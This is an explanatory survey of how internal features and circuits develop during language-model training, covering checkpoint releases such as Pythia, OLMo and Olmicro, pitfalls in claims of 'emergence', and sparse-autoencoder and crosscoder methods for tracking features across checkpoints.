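# Internal structure that emerges while large language models are trained: how it is studied and what company reports establish

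## Features, circuits, checkpoints and what "emergent" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers choose the network's layout and fill it with random numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure then adjusts over billions or trillions of words until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network uses to make predictions. Researchers who look inside nevertheless find considerable organisation: directions that track particular concepts, and small groups of components that together carry out a recognisable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer this organisation.

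Most work in the field examines how a finished model works. A newer branch studies how the model's internal organisation develops, using copies of the model saved during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens the first approach to anatomy and the second to embryology.

A model's training history can matter even to someone who cares only about the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount the case of neurons that respond to a single output class. These neurons once looked like a promising way to interpret a network because each seemed to have one clear meaning. Researchers then found that such neurons damage performance, which was puzzling until a study of training showed that they remain from its early phase.

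### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, that vector has 4,096 entries. Every layer then reads from the vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector at each text position the residual stream. The stream does no computing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

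Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a share $A_{ij}$ for that position and each earlier position $j$ (the shares are positive and sum to one), mixes the streams at those positions accordingly, and writes a transformed version of the mix:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The shares $A$ determine where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each layer maps the stream's vector to a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function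 converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

A model with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds patterns with a gap, in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. More elaborate computation needs layers that use the output of other layers.

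Because everything in the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much a single head contributed to a score, or subtract its contribution and observe the effect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that this linear structure also means one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason for any single entry of the vector to mean anything. If the stream represents concepts at all, researchers should expect to find them as directions.

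### Features, superposition and circuits

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to an interpretable concept. The concept might be French text or a closing bracket that the text still lacks.

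A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so neurons mostly don't stand for one feature each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. A model may have use for many more features than it has dimensions, and it can store the extra ones by letting features overlap.

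A two-dimensional space can store three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, if only one is active at a time. The readout along the active feature's direction is 1, and the readouts along the other two are −0.5. A neuron that turns negative inputs into zero removes these false readings without losing information. If two features are active, the readout for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and nothing can be read. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. High dimension also reduces overlap, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 1/64.

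Transformers also appear to be under pressure to economise on dimensions. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that, at the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again.

None of this proves that superposition occurs in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply it, and that the usual search methods can find interpretable features even without it. Anthropic's researchers have built much of their work on the idea. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that first went online in 2024, they found the theory useful in practice but wrote that "it still isn't that tested", and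 thought it quite plausible that some features are curved, many-dimensional shapes rather than single directions. The same uncertainty applies to the main tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, the second called an induction head, that continues a sequence from earlier in the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation always holds relative to a particular behaviour and a particular range of examples, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. If a circuit explains how a model completes repeated names in short English sentences, researchers need further tests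 to claim that it explains anything else.

### How training proceeds and what a checkpoint holds

Training reduces an error called the loss. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Each training step averages the loss over a large batch of text and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes the loss curve, which plots the loss over the course of training, as the simplest view of training. Each step in the Pythia runs covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and each run took 143,000 steps.

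Modern models are trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for the model of the same name, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Pretraining, by far the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, scientific papers and code. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens accustomed the model to long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

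Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, often using a program that checks the result. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

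A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. The weights are enough for studying a model's internals. Resuming training also requires the state of the optimiser (the running averages of past gradients that set the size of the next change) and knowledge of which data came next. Even a fairly full checkpoint may leave something out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed a model of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 family from its saved weights and optimiser state, but the software restored no state for the random-number generator. This did little harm because the model's layers used no random dropout.

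A checkpoint lets a researcher continue a training run, but does not guarantee an exact repeat of it. Ai2 restarted training of its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from the original starting weights to save more frequent checkpoints from the early phase. In the release description, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 warns that the new run is not identical to the original because training on large clusters is not deterministic.

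The last checkpoint in a series can also be misleading. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that Ai2 merged several midtraining runs to make the final OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A plot that draws a smooth line from one run's checkpoints to the published base model therefore hides the merging step, which is not training.

### Models with a public training history

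Many companies publish a model's final weights, but very few publish the checkpoints saved during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for those that do. It presents 16 models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group: eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. A script reconstructs the exact contents of every batch, so a researcher can tell which data a given checkpoint had been trained on.

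Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained network, ten fall at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the remaining 143 come every 1,000 steps. The closely spaced early checkpoints have proved valuable. In work on words with several meanings, Trott and Pam Rivière found that Pythia models began to tell the meanings apart around step 1,000, after some 2 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 series in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) starts with checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000. Olmo 3 used batches about twice as large, so its first interval covers roughly 4 billion tokens. If the same change happens in Olmo 3 after a similar number of tokens, it is over before the second checkpoint.

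However, Pythia is now dated. Its largest model scores near chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the suite has no post-training stages. Ai2's model families fill much of that gap. OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. For the smallest model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* includes a checkpoint for every 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 goes further, with public data, code, logs and checkpoints for every stage in two sizes. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of models that Ai2 trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage before it. Researchers can therefore compare how different kinds of post-training change the same base model.

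The published material for Olmo 3 7B is enough to rebuild the model. In September 2026, engineers at Google retrained it from scratch, through pretraining and midtraining, using different software and chips. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result matched the original on both the loss curve and test data. The replication was not fully independent, since Ai2's team is among the named authors.

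The newest family is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models, with five base models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps for most of training. According to the download page, Ai2's *Olmicro*, the release includes the full training state, so others can resume the runs. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight processors, so a university group could feasibly train it repeatedly. Olmicro is a hybrid, and 80% of its layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running summary forward instead of attending to every earlier token. A finding about attention heads in Pythia may therefore have no direct counterpart in Olmicro.

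| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Public checkpoints | Also public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion, two versions of each | 154 per model, dense in the first 512 steps | Data, exact data order, code |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Pretraining, midtraining and post-training | Data, code |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Every stage, including three lines of post-training at 7 billion | Data, code, training logs |
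| Olmicro (November 2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total, base training only | Data, code, full training state |

Other releases suit narrower questions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal, because Amber was trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal largely on code. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their MLP units, using 43 checkpoints of Ai2's OLMoE and a few from two other families. Ai2 (2026) also published Olmo Hybrid, a larger relative of Olmicro, with intermediate checkpoints and post-trained versions. *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 resumable states of flow models, a different design that produces text by gradually removing noise.

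Popular open-weight models such as Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 do not have public checkpoints from throughout training. Anyone can study the internals of the released models, but Ettinger and colleagues note that even the base model of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 is not public. Researchers have learned how internal structure develops from models of modest size, most of them much less capable than the leading commercial systems.

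### What "emergent" can mean

Writers on language models use "emergent" in at least three senses, and a finding can be emergent in one sense but not another.

Sometimes "emergent" means only that nobody designed the structure. A direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a text is in French would be emergent in this sense, but the stream itself is not, because engineers put it there. Sometimes the word means that the structure was absent early in training and present later. In a related usage, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Sometimes the word means that the structure appeared abruptly, within a small part of the training run.

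In practice, something can fit one of these meanings of "emergent" without fitting the others. A network with random weights has plenty of internal structure that nobody designed, even before it learns anything. Other changes happen gradually during training. Trott describes a study of small models whose predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of three, four and five words in turn. These patterns were absent at the start, but they developed in too orderly a sequence to be called "abrupt".

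Claims of abruptness need the most care, because the choice of measure can manufacture a jump. Suppose a task requires an answer ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors at different positions are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$. Let $p$ rise by the same amount between each of four evenly spaced checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Chance per token | Expected tokens right, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
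|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Scoring only complete answers gives almost nothing at A and B, a small score at C, and then a jump from 0.11 to 0.60, while counting the same model's correct tokens gives a straight line. The slope of $p^{10}$ is $10p^9$, so one extra percentage point of accuracy per token raises the complete-answer score over three hundred times as much at 0.95 as at 0.50.

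Critics of emergent abilities have made this argument forcefully, and some call the phenomenon a mirage. Kendiukhov reports their case and the reply that other researchers still found sharp jumps after switching to continuous measures. The two are compatible, because the arithmetic makes a leap in whole-answer accuracy poor evidence of a leap inside the model but does not rule one out.

Averages can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a sudden change. If a skill matters for 1% of tokens and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 within a few hundred steps, the overall loss falls by 0.04, which is easy to miss on a curve. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and co-authors that found this pattern in real training runs. The overall curve was smooth, and breakthroughs in particular skills became visible only when the researchers split the loss by type of example.

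Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely a change can be timed. If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, a change that took ten steps looks identical to one that took 900. Many of these papers also plot training time on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the later part of training and makes a slow late change look steep. A convincing claim that a change was abrupt therefore needs a measure that moves with the underlying probabilities, taken at checkpoints close enough together to show how long the change lasted.

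### Three grades of evidence

If a researcher suspects that an internal structure and an ability appear together in training because one explains the other, the easiest evidence to collect is a correlation across checkpoints. Trott and Rivière studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how strongly each attention head linked the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, two of the four heads in the third layer began to make this link just as the model got better at handling ambiguous words.

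Timing of this sort is suggestive, but many things change at once early in training, and two of them can coincide without being connected. Evidence from probes is also only suggestive. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it, and a powerful enough probe may be computing the property itself.

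Researchers can go further with a causal intervention, in which they change something inside the model while it runs and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, while activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a model given "The Colosseum is in" should answer "Rome". If replacing one component's activations with those from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shifts the answer to "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

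Trott and Rivière ablated their target heads at every checkpoint and compared the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen heads. Ablating the target heads impaired disambiguation more, except at the earliest checkpoints, where it had no effect because the ability had not yet developed. Ablation did not eliminate the ability, and in larger models, where several heads did overlapping work, losing any one of them mattered less. When the researchers varied the sentences, they found that some heads in the smallest models were doing something cruder than disambiguation, such as attending to the previous word. Trott is therefore reluctant to call them disambiguation heads.

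An ablation shows what a model relies on at that checkpoint, but not why the structure formed or whether the model would have acquired the ability another way without it. Answering those questions requires training again with something changed. To study gender bias, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues went back to earlier Pythia checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training on the same text, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Measured bias on their target benchmark fell. Since the rest of the setup stayed the same, the pronoun change is the obvious cause.

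That experiment links data to behaviour but does not examine the internal structure between them. Chen and co-authors, whose work Biderman, Khan and colleagues single out, studied that structure directly. They had noticed that a language model developed an internal representation of syntax rather suddenly, shortly before its grasp of grammar improved. They suspected that the representation triggered the improvement, so they altered training to change when the representation appeared. The results supported their suspicion, which observation alone could not have established. Such experiments are still scarce, mostly because training is expensive, but also because they require data, code and optimiser state that most developers do not release.

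All of this evidence needs a baseline, and the natural choice is the same network before training. The untrained model has the same layers, vocabulary and inputs as the trained one and lacks only the learning. If a method finds a structure equally strongly in both, learning cannot be the reason for it.

Comparisons with untrained networks have cast doubt on some established methods. Biderman, Khan and colleagues point to studies in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input matter most to a network) gave plausible-looking interpretations of networks with random weights. A random network still assigns each token its own fixed vector and passes that vector along, so a direction that responds to the word "Tuesday" exists before training starts. A researcher who reads the examples that activate it will find them coherent because the pattern comes from the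 text. Pythia, Olmo 3 and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 all include the untrained network among their checkpoints. Where a developer has published only final weights, a researcher can fill the same architecture with new random numbers, which gives a fair control for the method but not the starting point of that particular run.

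## Tracking features across checkpoints with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

To determine when a feature first appears in training, a researcher has to find it in one checkpoint and then recognise it in the others. Sparse autoencoders can find features within a checkpoint. Recognising the same feature across checkpoints proved harder, which led researchers to use the crosscoder, a modified autoencoder that takes input from many checkpoints at once.

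### From activations to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector $x$ from one layer at one text position and rebuilds it from a few entries of a long dictionary. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write the encoder and the decoder like this:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

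The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant, and sets every negative result to zero (this last step is the ReLU). The result, $f$, has one number per dictionary entry, and most of these numbers are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder adds up the columns in the proportions given by $f$ to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. Training adjusts both matrices to lower this loss:

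$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of entries, few of which would mean anything on their own. The penalty on each entry is scaled by the length of its column, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every $f_i$ and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

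Bayazit and colleagues trained dictionaries on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The dictionaries had 16,384 entries for activations of 2,048 numbers, and about 200 entries were active at a typical position. Researchers work out what an entry stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

If a researcher trains one autoencoder on an early checkpoint and another on a late one, entry 700 of the first has no relation to entry 700 of the second, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Comparing the directions of the columns may not help either. A model can rotate its residual stream without changing what it computes, so different directions may represent the same concept at different checkpoints. The two dictionaries may also divide the same material differently. For example, the first may have one entry for plural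 nouns, while the second has separate entries for plural nouns that name people and those that name objects. Even two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint from different seeds partly differ.

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, avoided the problem by comparing whole populations of features. They took six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters, from step 10 to step 988,240, and trained a separate autoencoder on each. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, each autoencoder kept only the 32 largest of its 32,768 entries. They classified a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Most features were mixed at the start, single-language features became more common in the middle of training, and mixed ones became more common again towards the end.

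The label "mixed" covers two kinds of feature. Early ones fired on unrelated fragments, while a typical late one fired on definitions of terms in either language. Inaba and colleagues found this by reading examples, and when they sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand, they also found a shift from single tokens to broader concepts. Since most of the checkpoints are a factor of ten apart, the data show the order of these stages but not their timing. In a later version of the work, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found that the bilingual tendency was stronger in larger models. They also inserted parts of the fully trained model's representations into a half-trained one to test whether the bilingual features matter for performance, and concluded that they do.

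Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used a single dictionary instead. They trained it on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using exam questions in subjects from physics to law, and applied it unchanged to 24 earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose unevenly. It fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and passed 99% by the end.

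The final figure is high partly because the researchers fitted the dictionary to the final checkpoint. The dictionary would miss a concept that existed earlier but pointed in another direction, and it would have no entry for a concept that vanished before the end of training. Sawmya and colleagues mention reorganisation as a possible cause of the dip. Their dictionary also allowed only one active entry per question, so it mostly tracks the question's topic, which a model can recognise without being able to answer the question.

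### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder gets round the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic in what they called a preliminary note, and other researchers later applied it to training. The crosscoder receives the activations $a^{\theta}(x)$ that each checkpoint $\theta$ produces for the same piece of text $x$. Its encoder combines them into one shared feature vector, and each checkpoint has a decoder of its own:

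$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the sparsity penalties of all the checkpoints:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\theta} \lVert a^{\theta}(x) - \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta} \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\theta}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

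Entry 700 now has the same activation for every checkpoint, and only its decoder columns can differ. The direction of a column shows where the feature points at that checkpoint. Its length, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present. An invented example with three features shows how researchers read these norms:

| Feature | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 | Reading |
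|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "Tuesday" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Present before training, then fades |
| Plural nouns | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Forms by step 1,000 and grows |
| Words that follow "of" | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Forms early and disappears |

The reading works because any column with length above zero adds a penalty to the loss. Suppose that a plural noun adds a vector of length $s$ to the activations of some checkpoint, and fix the shared activation $f_i$ at 1. A column of length $w$ in the same direction as that vector then contributes $(s-w)^2 + \lambda w$ to the loss. This contribution is smallest at $w = s - \lambda/2$, or at $w = 0$ if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If the checkpoint has no trace of the concept, $s$ is zero, so the best column has length zero.

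### When a shared feature looks new

The same formula also makes some existing concepts look new at a later checkpoint. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept with strength 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1.0 at a late one has best column lengths of 0 and 0.75. A researcher who compares these lengths will conclude that the concept is specific to the later checkpoint, although it already had a fifth of its final strength at the earlier one. Over a whole training run, this shrinkage makes concepts seem to emerge later and disappear earlier than they do.

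A shared feature can also look specific to one checkpoint if the crosscoder learns a separate entry for it at each checkpoint. Suppose a concept is present at two checkpoints with column lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. One shared entry incurs a penalty of $f \times (0.6 + 0.8)$. Two private entries that fire on the same text, one for each checkpoint, incur the same penalty, $0.6f + 0.8f$. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages the duplicate. If the concept's activation pattern shifts slightly during training, two entries will fit better than one, and the plot will show one feature disappearing as another appears.

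Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared two models at a time in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that features exclusive to one model tended to fire on a lot of text and to mix several meanings. A list of "new" features therefore needs checking before anyone interprets it.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to cap the number of active entries instead of penalizing their size, as Inaba and colleagues did in their autoencoders. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak columns. It also discourages duplicates, because two private entries use two of the places allowed under the cap, while a shared entry uses one. Another remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for shared features and penalize them less. Researchers can also check a suspicious feature after training by keeping its activations fixed and fitting, with no penalty, how much of its direction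 each model contains. In the example above, that fit would recover the missing 0.2.

### Pythia's features from step 0 to step 143,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of the run. Their main crosscoders used activations from one middle layer of each model. The largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 entries, 128 times the width of the model's residual stream, and the dictionary for the larger model had 32,768.

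Their sparsity penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, which removes most of the shrinkage for strong features but little of it for weak ones. To test whether decoder norms reflect the model's activations, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on those activations at each checkpoint to predict when a feature would fire. The norms and the probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87, so features with larger norms at a checkpoint were usually easier to predict from its activations.

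The 32 checkpoints include step 0, so later ones can be compared with an untrained network. Some features were already present at step 0. They weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. In the first two layers of the small model, most features were of this kind, which fits other evidence that early layers mainly handle single tokens.

Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000. This timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. Some features reached full strength abruptly, while others took much of the run. Most lasted once they had formed and were present in more than 60% of the selected checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints fall at or after step 1,000, so a feature that formed then had to be present in nearly all of them to exceed 60%.

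Features also changed direction around step 1,000, and for most of them the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. They then turned more slowly, and their directions at the end of training still resembled those just after the change. For this reason alone, a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint, like that of Sawmya and colleagues, would detect very little before step 1,000.

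#### Simple features first, complex ones later

To see whether complex features arrive later, Ge and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, from 1 for a feature tied to one specific word to 5 for one that unites varied contexts under a theme. The correlation between this score and the step at which the feature peaked was 0.31. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

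Comparing particular types of features gave a clearer result. In the larger model, the researchers used simple rules to identify features that respond to the preceding token, features that respond when an earlier sequence repeats, and features that stay active throughout a certain kind of context. The preceding-token features appeared between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the repetition and context features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

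#### Two proposed phases

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features are forming. To find out what the model learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the real frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. The gap closed quickly in both cases, while the training loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. The researchers call this period the statistical learning phase and propose that a feature learning phase follows it.

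As further evidence, they measured how much of the activation space the features occupy. For feature $i$, with $\hat{W}_i$ standing for its decoder column rescaled to length 1, they computed:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. If two features of equal length point the same way, each has $D_i = 1/2$, so together they count as one dimension. The sum of $D_i$ across all features fell and then rose around the turning point, and in the small model it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think that the features present from the start are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

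The evidence for two phases is that several curves match in timing, in two models from one family. Both models were trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. The summed loss may also favour long-lived features, because a dictionary entry that helps reconstruct 21 checkpoints lowers the total more than one that helps reconstruct three. The dictionary may therefore leave out features that existed only briefly in early training.

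#### Linking features to performance

Ge and colleagues then tested which features the small model relies on for three kinds of task: making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated sequence, and choosing the right name to finish a sentence, such as "Mary" when Mary and John are in a shop and John hands someone a drink. They scored each feature by its estimated effect on a measure of performance $m$, for instance how much more probable the right verb is than the wrong one:

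$$\mathrm{attr}_i = \big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence and $\tilde{x}$ is an altered one, for example with a singular subject instead of a plural one. The first factor is how much the feature changes between the two sentences, and the second is how sensitive the result is to the feature. Because that sensitivity varies between the two sentences, the researchers averaged it over ten intermediate points.

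For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, came later. Three of these features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The way the model did the task seems to have kept changing after it had learned to do it.

To test the scores, Ge and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features and, in a separate test, removed all the others. For most tasks, removing a few tens of the 98,304 features was enough to destroy performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. In the task with names, however, removing the top features did great damage, but keeping only those features did not restore performance. The study did not experiment with changes to training, so it does not show why the features formed when they did.

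Ge and colleagues also found a false birth of the kind the penalty permits. Three entries in the largest dictionary responded to long stretches of repeated text, but each was present only during its own part of the run. When they searched for similar entries, they found almost exactly one active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, while the total number of such entries grew with the size of the dictionary. So the concept persisted, and the larger dictionaries divided it among more entries. They regard such splitting as rare and found it mainly in features that fire very often.

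### From presence to use

Bayazit and colleagues' study centres on the difference between features that are merely present and features that affect a particular behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement. A typical test item begins "The octopi" and checks whether the model gives "have" a higher probability than "has". Harder items put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".

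They used crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, which takes much less compute than covering a whole run. A triplet took about 12 hours on one processor. They chose checkpoints by looking for large changes in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, so the main triplet was the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The first two are at about steps 512 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. They chose similar triplets for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and for BLOOM, a multilingual model of about the same size.

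For each feature they estimated an indirect effect (IE), the damage from switching it off. They first defined a score that is higher when the model does worse:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

The indirect effect is the value of $m$ after removal minus its value before. Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, and removing a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.3. Then $m$ rises from −1.10 to −0.51, and the indirect effect is 0.59. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) compares the size of this effect at checkpoint $c$ with its total over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

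$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

If the same feature had an effect of 0.15 at one earlier checkpoint, the two scores would be 0.20 and 0.80. With three checkpoints, each feature has three scores that add up to one, apart from rounding. Some of the Pythia features that Bayazit and colleagues describe had these values:

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
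|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The most important features were tied to particular words or word pieces early in training and to grammatical classes later. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off, so a benchmark score alone would not reveal it. Among the 100 most important features, many were shared between the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but each checkpoint also had its own clusters of features.

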